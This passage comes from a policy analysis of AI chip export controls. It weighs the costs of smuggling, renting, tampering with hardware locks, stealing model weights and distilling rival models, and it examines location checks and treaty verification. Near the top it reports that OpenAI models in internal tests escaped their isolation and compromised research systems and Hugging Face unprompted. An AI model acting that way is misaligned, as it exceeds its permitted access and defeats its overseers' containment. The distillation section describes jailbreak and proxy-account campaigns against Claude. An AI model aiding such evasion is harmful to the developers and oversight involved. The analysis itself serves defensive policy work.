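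The companies accept that they need to do better. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, names RAND's level 4 in its recommendations for the industry, as the newsletter thezvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In October OpenAI called on governments to require frontier developers to secure their systems, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The same document reports that during internal tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. If AI can do this unprompted, theft is probably getting cheaper for people who deliberately use AI for it.

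Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, told the *Financial Times* that better security would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks and restrict what employees can see. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that such measures could slow model development. Companies racing their competitors therefore have a reason to delay them, which helps explain why Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want Washington to treat laboratory security as a national security responsibility. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach the top security level, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to define what that would require.

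No public source gives the cost of stealing a frontier model, but the cost at which theft breaks even with buying chips can be calculated. The laboratory's 90-day run takes 216 million H100-equivalent-hours. At the invented prices, those hours would cost $456 million on governed chips without a lock and $580 million on the cheapest alternative chips. If a theft costs less than $456 million, the laboratory would rather steal the model than train it, even with no lock on the chips. Hardening can push the laboratory towards theft only if the theft costs between $456 million and $580 million. Both thresholds would be up to ten times higher if a theft also saved the cost of experiments.

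A theft can fail, so the comparison should use the expected cost of a success. Suppose, using invented figures, that each attempt costs $50 million and has a one-in-five chance of working. An attacker who could keep trying would pay $250 million on average, well below either threshold. A state might pay less because it maintains hacking tools and teams for many purposes. RAND therefore warns that the full cost of developing an attack overstates what one more operation costs a state. It cites an estimate that North Korea spends about $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, roughly the price of this one training run.

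### Distillation

A distiller copies a stronger model's behaviour without obtaining its weights. It sends that model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, breaks down Anthropic's figures by company: more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Anthropic later attributed another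 28.8 million exchanges, made between 22 April and 5 June, to Alibaba.

By September, Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba to 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That period overlaps with the one covered by the earlier count, so adding the figures might count some exchanges twice. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic now accuses seven laboratories, including Xiaomi and Zhipu (Z.AI).

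US officials have made similar accusations. In April Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memorandum on distillation campaigns. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) summarises these campaigns as the coordinated use of proxy accounts and jailbreaks, mostly from China. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it omits the cost of acquiring data through distillation.

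Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that the Chinese government threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models. SCSP reports that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about its supply of chips.

These accusations need some caution. The exchange counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both models came out after that period. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but it could not have used them for the original R1, which came out in January 2025.

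#### What distillation costs and how much it transfers

Even the largest alleged campaign would have been cheap compared with training a frontier model. If each of the 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens at $25 per million tokens, both invented figures, the answers would total 302 billion tokens and cost about $7.6 million. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training a model of that size on another 302 billion would take about 2% as much compute, or under three days on 1,000 H800s. The distiller can download the capable model it needs to start from.

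How much capability this money buys is much less clear. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports Kratsios's view that the copies lack the full capabilities of the American originals but can sell for less. The US agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. SCSP puts Kimi K3 at 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5 at 163. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a five-point gap corresponds to roughly a twofold difference in effective compute.

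That is close, but it doesn't show how much of K3's performance came from Claude. Moonshot also has skilled engineers and computing power abroad. SCSP accepts that Chinese companies have made real engineering gains and that benchmark scores cannot separate these from the effects of distillation. The gap between the best American and Chinese models has not closed steadily either, since it was about 3 points in January 2025 and about 9 that November. A better test would be to train two copies of one model with the same compute, give only one a rival's answers, and compare the results on tasks those answers did not cover.

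#### Why it is hard to stop

The US agencies recommend that AI companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with one another and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Each measure has limits. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges went through almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, or about 26 a day per account, which many legitimate programmers would exceed. The 151 million exchanges in the later figure went through just over 3,500 accounts, or more than 400 a day per account, which is easier to notice.

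Altered answers harm honest customers whom the company wrongly suspects, and the agencies report that distillers already check the quality of the answers they receive. Intermediaries known as "transfer stations" hide who is asking. Distillers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale considers much harder to stop than direct extraction. Still, such defences have reportedly slowed Z.AI.

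### The next model

A copied model falls behind once its original developer trains a better one, so a single theft or distillation campaign helps a company competing at the frontier for only a few months. To train a successor, the company needs the compute it avoided using by copying, and the knowledge of how to use it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that, unlike weights, this knowledge is not stored in a single file. Much of it is in source code, internal messages and researchers' heads. A thief may get some of it, perhaps from one short conversation, but is unlikely to get it all.

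The copied model could help with the research, but using it that way would also take chips. The alternative is to copy the next model as well, though this can't put the copier ahead of the original developer. A thief who still has access to the developer's systems might do it at very little cost, while a distiller has to regain access whenever the developer closes its accounts. A distiller with working accounts can follow new releases closely. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

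### Which rules a copied model defeats

Copying a model most undermines rules meant to keep a dangerous capability from certain actors. According to Faisal, the US government disclosed in early December that AI companies had made discoveries that could threaten the encryption protecting the global economy. Someone who stole a model able to make such discoveries might need only a few servers to use it. If a chip's lock is meant to prevent that, its strength matters much less than the security of the model's weights.

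Copying also gets around a limit on the size of training runs, because the training took place on somebody else's chips. A government could keep every training run on its declared chips within the agreed limit and still obtain a model whose training exceeded it.

Copying a finished model does not get around a limit on total computing capacity, because every additional copy needs chips to run on. Such a limit might be meant to restrict how many people a company can serve, how many AI agents an army can run at once, or how much research a rival can automate. Based on the figures for GPT-4, a laboratory with a stolen model and 100 million users would still need about 72,000 H100-equivalents. If it could get them by the same routes as before, its hardening ceiling would still be $15,000 per chip.

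## How does the risk of being caught change the ranking of routes?

The prices so far leave out what an attacker could lose if someone finds out. Detection can cost a company its chips, a fine or its next shipment, and can send its managers to prison. A state may face retaliation. The economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) made such losses part of the price of an offence, by treating the offender as someone who compares its expected return with the return from doing something else. If q is the chance of detection and D is the loss it would cause, then:

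expected cost of a route = price + q × D

### When the cheaper route becomes the dearer one

At the invented prices, a governed chip with a weak lock costs an attacker $50,000 and the cheapest alternative costs $60,000. If the alternative is legal, and the attacker has to buy it to replace a governed chip seized by the authorities, D is $60,000.

| Chance of losing the governed chip | Expected cost, lock defeated | Alternative | Hardening ceiling |
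|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 |
| 10% | $56,000 | $60,000 | $9,000 |
| 25% | $65,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| 80% | $98,000 | $60,000 | −$33,000 |

The governed chip becomes the dearer choice once the chance of losing it exceeds one in six. The ceiling now has to include the risk on both sides:

hardening ceiling = (A + expected loss on the alternative) − (L + expected loss on the governed chip)

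At a 25% risk of being caught, this attacker would not want the governed chip even if it had no lock. But if the alternative is a smuggled chip with the same expected loss, the two losses cancel out and the ceiling stays at $15,000. The ceiling rises if the alternative is riskier than the governed chip.

Attackers can weigh the same average loss differently. A 10% chance of losing $60,000 and a 60% chance of losing $10,000 both cost $6,000 on average, but a small firm that could not survive the larger loss would fear the first much more. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to a harsher punishment, which would imply that offenders like taking risks.

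### Discovery years later

The table assumes that the authorities take the chip before it has done any work. If they instead discover the offence after five years and fine the attacker $60,000 per chip, an attacker who discounts the future at an invented rate of 15% a year would value that fine at about $30,000 today. A 25% chance of the fine then has an expected cost of about $7,500, so the governed chip, at $57,500, is the cheaper route again. By the time of the fine, the chip could have been used for about 20 training runs of 90 days each, and the attacker can still keep the models after paying.

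Most of the evidence on detection concerns this late kind. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of the compute diverted to China has come to light, with a median of 25%, although an endnote gives the range as 10% to 60%. It bases the figure partly on detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, which it considers better comparisons than drug smuggling because they involve financial deception, as chip smuggling does. It also expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender exposes that person's earlier deals.

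The 25% detection rate is an assumption, but Epoch AI's figures allow a rough check. Its resale-market estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents does not depend on that rate. The 282,000 H100-equivalents in public allegations would be 40% of that estimate if every allegation were true, and 20% if half were.

However, Epoch AI left out diversions that are known to have failed, so the 25% rate mostly describes successfully diverted chips and does not measure a buyer's chance of losing them. That chance, q in the table, could be far below 25%, while 25% may be a fair guess at a smuggler's chance of eventual exposure. The rate is also a share of volume, and two very large schemes account for most of the allegations, so it is a poor estimate of the odds for a dealer who moves a few hundred chips.

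### Who pays when a scheme fails

US law allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each wilful violation of export controls. US penalties on companies have varied widely relative to the sales involved. In 2023 the Commerce Department fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million, or 27% of the sales involved, for selling about $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei. In 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design tools, agreed to pay more than $140 million, or roughly three times the sales involved, over about $45 million of sales to a Chinese military university. Neither case involved AI chips. In an AI chip case, the Justice Department announced in December 2025 that it had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash while breaking up a smuggling network.

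Whether fines on this scale would deter a smuggler depends on which ratio applies. In the broker deals of 2024–25, chips with a manufacturer's price of about $25,000 sold for about $50,000, which left a margin of about $25,000 to cover all the smuggler's costs and risks. With a 25% chance of detection, a fine at Seagate's ratio would cost the smuggler an average of about $3,400 per chip, a modest share of that margin. A fine at Cadence's ratio would cost about $39,000 on average, which is more than the entire margin.

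Both companies had assets to lose and a reason to settle, but a typical smuggling operation has neither. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, describes shell companies or distributors in Malaysia and other third countries that import chips legally and ship them on to China, after which the shell companies disappear.

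The Chinese buyer risks even less, because Chinese law does not forbid the sale of export-controlled chips. The smuggler carries most of the legal risk and charges for it, so the black-market price already includes that risk. An analyst who starts from this price should add only what the buyer could lose, such as a deposit or access to legal suppliers.

### Who can see each route

| Route | Who is best placed to notice | What the attacker could lose |
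|---|---|---|
| Tampering in one's own data centre | Inspectors, if the owner admits them, or a regulator whose checks go unanswered | Chips, operating licence, future supply |
| Smuggling | Manufacturers, customs officers, and outsiders who read trade records | Mostly the smuggler's goods, money and liberty |
| Renting under another name | The cloud provider | Access, including to unfinished work |
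| Using Chinese-made chips | Almost anyone | Little inside China, but users abroad risk US sanctions |
| Stealing a model | The victim's security staff | Very little, since nobody can take back every copy |

Tampering is the most private of these routes because it needs no shipment and no seller. An owner who keeps inspectors out and whose chips don't report to anyone has little risk of being caught. Smuggling leaves records even when nobody involved talks. Kondi traced it from Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers, without access to smugglers' books.

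A cloud provider that learns who its customer really is can stop a training run halfway through, and this kind of detection harms an attacker most. Theft is hard to notice because the original stays where it was, and discovering it late achieves almost nothing. These differences favour Chinese chips and other legal routes for a company that fears prosecution, but they make theft look even more attractive to a state hacking from its own territory.

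### How a location check works

Location checks are meant to make diversion easier to detect. In a ping-based check, a server sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150 × t kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in two milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres, which is consistent with a data centre in Johor. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not reply in less than 17 milliseconds.

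Real replies take longer than the minimum because signals travel through optical fibre at about two-thirds the speed of light and cables don't run straight, so the estimate tends to place a chip too far away. An owner can make the chip seem more distant by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without obtaining the key or another device that can sign for the chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe combining the distances from several servers to narrow down the location.

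Timing-based location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two neighbouring data centres or two sides of a border. Satellite positioning is more precise, but its signals don't reach well into data centres and are easier to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore favoured timing.

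The main weakness of a location check is the secret key. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A location check therefore needs some tamper resistance, but only enough to protect the key.

The checks are cheap. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, was 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If the system covers a million chips, even the highest figure is $12.50 per chip per year.

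#### What CSET's simulations found

In October 2026 CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published the most systematic comparison of ways to check a chip's location. Feldgoise told Tavenner in an interview that they had judged physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria.

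The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks, so the ranking is fairly robust to the team's assumptions, at least within the range they tried. The simulations don't show how much smuggling the checks would prevent, which Feldgoise called unknowable. The team would keep physical inspections for following up on suspicious results.

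Such follow-up matters because a ping can reach only a chip that is switched on and connected. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) points out that pinging reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which Transformer reports is typically when smugglers divert them. The first sign of a diverted chip may therefore be that it never responds. A chip that doesn't respond might also be broken or still in its box, so someone has to inspect it in person.

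#### What a check adds to the smuggler's price

If a location check flags a chip in Shenzhen, the chip still works as well as it did before, unless it also needs an operating licence. The check changes q, and therefore the price an intermediary charges, but not the tampering cost of the computing itself.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reseller in Southeast Asia expects to earn $100 million from legitimate sales over the next five years and would lose all of it if caught diverting chips. If location checks raise the chance of detection from 10% to 25%, they add 15% of $100 million, or $15 million, to the expected cost of diversion. For a reseller diverting 1,000 governed chips, that is $15,000 per chip. Passing this on to the buyer would raise the landed cost from $45,000 to $60,000 per chip and reduce the hardening ceiling to zero. For a reseller diverting 10,000 chips, the added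 cost is only $1,500 per chip.

A shell company set up for one deal has no legitimate business to lose, so location checks would hardly affect the price of smuggling through it. The checks would tend to push smuggling from established resellers towards shell companies. Avellar's proposal to pair them with deeper searches into who owns a buyer is a sensible response, since the searches happen before the chips leave the exporter.

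#### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence relies on the same fear of losing business. Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with operations in Malaysia, said the company would install the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A smuggler would not have that reason to install it.

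The tool still covers only 100,000 chips. If all of them were Blackwells, they would amount to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports the tool depends on work only on Blackwell chips and their successors, which excludes the H100s and H200s that have also been smuggled. Nvidia has not said when its new requirement will start or what will happen to cloud companies that refuse. Like any location check, the tool also does nothing to stop people from renting chips remotely.

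The Chip Security Act would turn location checks from a supplier's condition into a legal requirement. Its House committee approved it by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that it would cost the government $12 million through 2031. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Faisal wrote on 4 December that congressional leaders could release that bill's text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances look good.

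How much the Act would raise q depends on what the Commerce Department accepts as a check. The options Newsroom America lists include pings, inspections and companies' own attestations, and a dishonest reseller would attest falsely. The reporting duty that Rehman quotes may be more useful. Companies would have to report evidence of tampering to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and also tell it when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, so the Bureau would get a lead when a chip fails to respond for too long.

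The Act would be slow to take effect. The deadline for requiring a mechanism is one year, up from 180 days in the 2025 version. Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment.

### A state that hides nothing

A state that openly requisitions foreign chips on its own territory, or breaks their locks in a government laboratory, has an expected loss from detection close to zero, so the ceiling returns to A − L. The exception is a state that still buys chips from the country whose locks it is breaking, because it could lose the next shipment. That threat weakens as the chip trade between the two countries shrinks, and the United States and China have already cut off much of theirs.

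### A state that breaks an agreement in secret

The ranking changes most for a government that has signed an international limit on training and wants to exceed it secretly. It cannot openly order more Huawei chips or lease a cluster abroad, so the prices of those routes no longer matter. It can either tamper with the chips it has declared to inspectors or fill a hidden facility with undeclared ones.

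Suppose a state wants to carry out one secret 90-day run. It already owns the declared chips, so the landed cost (L) is only the value of the permitted work they would have done in that time, or about $5,000 per chip at the earlier figure of $2.28 an hour. For the hidden facility, assume that each chip costs $60,000 and that the concealed building, power supply and secrecy add $40,000. Before counting any risk, the ceiling is $100,000 − $5,000 = $95,000, more than six times the firm's $15,000. The ceiling would be lower for a state planning many runs, because it would give up more permitted work and could reuse the hidden site.

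Now suppose that exposure would cost the state $500,000 per chip in sanctions and lost trust, and that other governments have a 30% chance of finding the hidden site. If inspectors have only a 10% chance of noticing tampering, the ceiling rises to $195,000. The declared chips would then need very strong locks. If inspectors have a 49% chance of noticing, the ceiling falls to zero, and tamper evidence alone is enough to make the hidden site the better option. In general, tamper evidence is enough when:

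chance of finding tampering ≥ chance of finding the hidden site + (A − L)/D

With these figures, inspectors need to be 19 percentage points better at finding tampering than at finding hidden sites. If exposure would cost $5 million per chip, they need to be only about two points better. A government's declared chips therefore need less tamper resistance when it fears exposure more.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone could reliably detect hidden data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. They suggest that inspectors may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips, and would put more effort into tracking the chips themselves. Tracking raises A by making undeclared chips scarcer. They are not scarce now, since Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, more than six times as many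 as a hidden facility would need for a 100,000-chip run. Rehman therefore objects that the Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user.

Finding tampering among declared chips may be much easier, because a large run needs many tampered chips. If a state has tampered with 10,000 of its 100,000 declared chips, inspectors who examine 22 at random have a 90% chance of picking at least one tampered chip. If they recognise the traces of tampering only half the time, they need to examine 45 to have the same chance of detecting it.

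However, inspectors can catch tampering only if it leaves traces, and can stop a training run only if they arrive before it ends. An attack that works entirely in software may leave no trace, and the researchers who defeated Intel's and AMD's server protections in 2025 say their attack leaves none either. With yearly visits, inspectors could find proof of cheating months after a state had finished its run, so stopping a 90-day run takes unannounced visits several times a year. Where a single forbidden model could do irreparable harm, or where a government might expel the inspectors once it was ready to start, evidence of tampering would come too late, and the chips would need protections that tampering can't defeat.

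## How does the ceiling move while a chip is in service?

A designer has to settle most of a chip's physical protection before the factory makes it, but the prices of the alternative routes keep changing for as long as the chip is in use. The ceiling therefore depends on the date (t):

hardening ceiling(t) = A(t) − L(t)

### How far ahead a designer has to look

Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that adding new security hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Once a new generation goes on sale, the previous one stays useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Chips without the new hardware would therefore drop out of frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work, or between the second half of 2030 and late 2034 if they start now. CNAS's figures imply a range that ends at nearly the same time but starts about two years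 later. If growth in the world's compute slowed, older chips would matter for longer.

The turnover estimate rests on Epoch AI's data on Nvidia. Chips of the Ampere generation, which first appear in the data in 2020, made up 87% of the company's installed computing power at the end of 2022 and only 21% two years later. But in June 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that five-year-old servers with A100s, the main Ampere chip, had tripled in price in China to as much as $82,000. A lock may therefore have to last longer against firms that adapt existing models than against laboratories that train new ones.

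If a lock takes four years to design and the chip is then used for five, the lock will still be in use in late 2035, which is too far ahead for anyone to forecast A.

### Gradual changes

Some changes in the ceiling are slow enough to plan for. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, which lowers A for anyone who can get the newest chips. But the rise was uneven, at 6% a year until mid-2024 and then close to a doubling each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Chinese chips are improving too, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

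The ageing of lock-free chips has the opposite effect. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). If every new chip from some date on had a lock, and growth continued at that rate, lock-free chips would make up 30% of the world's compute after one year, 9% after two and 3% after three.

Their number would fall much more slowly than their share. Epoch AI assumes that a data-centre chip lasts five years on average, though the estimates in its sources range from three years to more than nine. The laboratory's A would therefore rise well before the firm's, but better algorithms would partly offset the rise for an attacker with a fixed goal.

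### Sudden changes

Other changes happen within weeks. In late 2025 a server with Nvidia's B300 chips sold in China for about 4 million yuan, or $570,000, according to The Next Web (2026). By April 2026 it cost about $1 million, after the arrest of a Supermicro co-founder and a wider crackdown on smuggling. Demand from Chinese technology companies also pushed the price up, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. In late November servers were on offer for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price, according to Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026). The Star's *Nvidia servers hit US$3mil in China’s grey market as US closes loopholes* (2026) put the price at $3 million in early December. With eight chips in a server, the price per H100-equivalent rose from about $29,000 to $150,000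 in a year.

The November rule on renting explains little of this rise. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported a price of $2.8 million ten days before the rule took effect. The hardening ceiling may also have risen less than the price, since a crackdown on smuggling can raise L along with A.

The rule had a clearer effect on rents, though the effect depended on where the customer was. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reported that international rents for B300s fell, while rents inside China rose by almost 10% from mid-November. The same event can therefore move the ceiling in opposite directions for two attackers. Closing one route can also add supply to another. A week after the rule took effect, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reported that thousands of B300s had gone up for sale.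 The extra supply did not last, or did not reach everyone, since by early December resellers in Shenzhen told reporters that they had none left and were offering older chips instead.

Beijing can move A just as abruptly. While Chinese customs officers were holding H200s at the border, resellers valued eight-chip servers at 50% above the official Chinese list price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. A new licence would lower A. According to 方, President Trump has said that the United States may allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two to three years, once a newer generation is out. A lock that engineers start designing today might reach the market at about the same time as those unlocked chips.

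### A five-year path with invented prices

Suppose that the invented prices for A and L buy a chip with five years of work ahead of it. Someone who buys the same chip in year 3 gets only the last three years, and those are worth less because newer chips have come out. If the value of a year's work falls by 30% each year, the rate at which Epoch AI assumes Nvidia's chip prices fall, the last three years provide 39% of the total. The ceiling shrinks in proportion:

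ceiling in year t = share of compute value left × (A − L)

In the table, L stays at $45,000 for a full five years of work. A starts at $60,000 and falls by $3,000 a year as Chinese chips improve. In the second version, a government closes the rental route at the start of year 3, and the next-cheapest alternative costs $110,000.

| Year | Compute value left | A, renting stays possible | Ceiling | A, rental route closes | Ceiling |
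|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $60,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 64% | $57,000 | $7,700 | $57,000 | $7,700 |
| 3 | 39% | $54,000 | $3,500 | $110,000 | $25,000 |
| 4 | 21% | $51,000 | $1,300 | $107,000 | $13,000 |
| 5 | 9% | $48,000 | $300 | $104,000 | $5,000 |

A designer who matched the lock to the first year's ceiling would aim for a tampering cost of $15,000. If renting stays possible, that is more than enough from year 2 onwards. If the rental route closes, an attacker in year 3 can save about $10,000 a chip by breaking the lock, or $1 billion on 100,000 chips. By year 4 the lock is strong enough again, because the work the chip can still do is worth less than the cost of breaking the lock.

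The ceiling depends heavily on when A changes. If A had jumped to $110,000 at the start of year 2, the ceiling would have reached $42,000. If the same jump had come at the start of year 5, the ceiling would have stayed below $6,000.

Now suppose the designer expects the closure and aims for $25,000, but the rental route stays open and good domestic chips go on sale for $40,000 in year 3. The ceiling then becomes negative, and the extra $10,000 of tamper resistance is never useful.

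The 30% rate may also be wrong. In 2026 a shortage of compute made older chips more valuable. Six months earlier, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most observers had expected rents to fall steeply. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median advertised rent for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, though the mix of listings changed. If each year's work kept its full value, the chip would retain 60% of its value in year 3 and 40% in year 4. The closure would then put the ceiling at $39,000 and $25,000 in those years, and the $15,000 lock would be too weak for two years instead of one.

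### What an attacker gains by taking time

An attack can be worth developing even if it is ready only years after the chip goes on sale. Suppose the laboratory spends $50 million and three years finding a reusable software flaw, and can use it from the start of year 4. Even if renting is still possible, using the flaw instead saves $1,300 a chip, or $130 million on 100,000 chips, which is more than the attack cost. If the flaw were ready a year later, it would save only $30 million, which is less than the attack cost. If the rental route has closed, the flaw is worth $1.3 billion in year 4. The firm with 1,000 chips could not justify the $50 million on its own in any year, since even a per-chip ceiling of $25,000 would save it only $25 million.

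These calculations assume that the chips are as old as the design. If the manufacturer is still selling the same model in year 4, the flaw also unlocks new chips with more years of service left, so it is worth more.

An attacker with a fixed goal may save more by waiting than by breaking a governed chip's lock. Renting a B300 cost $4.55 an hour in November 2025 and $7.19 a year later, according to Stan, a rise of 58%. If algorithms became three times as efficient in that year, as one of the estimates for training implies, a renter who waited would have needed a third of the hours and paid 47% less for the same capability. Buying a governed chip and breaking its lock would save only 25% at the invented prices ($45,000 instead of $60,000), even if breaking the lock cost nothing.

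Waiting would have been a bad choice for anyone who had to buy smuggled B300 servers. Their price rose more than fivefold, so even with algorithms three times as efficient, the same capability would have cost about 75% more. Waiting is also a bad choice for a laboratory racing its competitors, or for any attacker who would lose more from a year's delay than they would save from a lower price.

### Ways to keep the lock adjustable

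Firmware is the quickest part of a lock to change. Petrie and Aarne want FlexHEG, their sealed supervising processor, to accept an update only if enough parties named in advance authorise it. Updates could also change the rules for approving later ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest using firmware to limit chips to approved functions, for instance by blocking training runs spread over more than 16 processors. They describe a stricter scheme in which a chip runs only workloads that a verifier has signed. They expect this scheme to take two to five years to develop and warn that it could be very difficult to make robust on existing hardware.

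An update can fix a flaw in the lock's logic, but it cannot add a sensor or another thousand security blocks. The holder of a smuggled chip can also refuse the update, unless the chip needs a current licence to run. A chip whose lock the attacker has already defeated may ignore it.

A manufacturer could instead build in hardware that can't be added later and leave it switched off until the ceiling rises. Petrie and Aarne describe tiny one-time switches, called antifuses, that would permanently disable a chip after tampering but have to be part of the original design. Other protections could be added to finished boards. For example, a replacement network controller could monitor the data it carries between servers. Retrofitting is faster, but the owner has to let engineers in, and an attacker can more easily separate the added part from the chip.

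Strengthening the lock with each generation limits how long a bad forecast matters, but an attacker can still use older governed chips whose locks have been broken. If those chips can supply equivalent compute for $50,000, that becomes the alternative cost for the new generation, and the new ceiling is $50,000 − $45,000 = $5,000. A much stronger lock on the new chip would then add little protection until the older chips became scarce or obsolete.

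The most cautious approach is to design for the highest plausible ceiling from the start. In the invented example, if the rental route might close in year 2, that ceiling is $42,000, almost three times the first year's. This approach is easiest to justify for treaty chips, because a single failure could be irreparable and a rival might block later updates.

Some preparation for stronger tamper protection can be done without adding anything to the chip. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), export rules could speed up deployment by requiring tamper response, but no existing standards for tamper protection suit AI chips. Writing a standard and testing a design now would shorten the delay if a government later decided it needed stronger protection.

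### The case against paying for unused options

A defender who builds a stronger lock into a chip but leaves it switched off is buying an option, paying a little now for the right to use the lock later. Whether the option is worth buying depends on the chance (p) that the defender will need the lock. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stronger lock costs $300 a chip if it is active from the start. A dormant version costs $100 a chip now and another $250 if it is activated, including testing and false alarms. If the rental route closes, the stronger lock is worth $1,000 a chip to the defender.

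| Choice | Expected cost or loss per chip |
|---|---|
| No stronger lock | $1,000 × p |
| Active from the start | $300 |
| Dormant until needed | $100 + $250 × p |

The dormant version is best if the chance of closure is between about 13% and 80%. Below that range the defender should leave out the stronger lock, and above it the lock should be active from the start.

This calculation assumes that every chip is at risk. If only one in ten would reach an unauthorised user, the average benefit falls to $100 a chip. The dormant version already costs that much before activation, so it would lose money even if the closure were certain. Honest customers would pay most of that cost. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate cost increases of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if a regulation required it and 20% with high-level support. For a $40,000 B300, 1% is $400. The invented $100 is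 well below that, but several such options together might exceed it.

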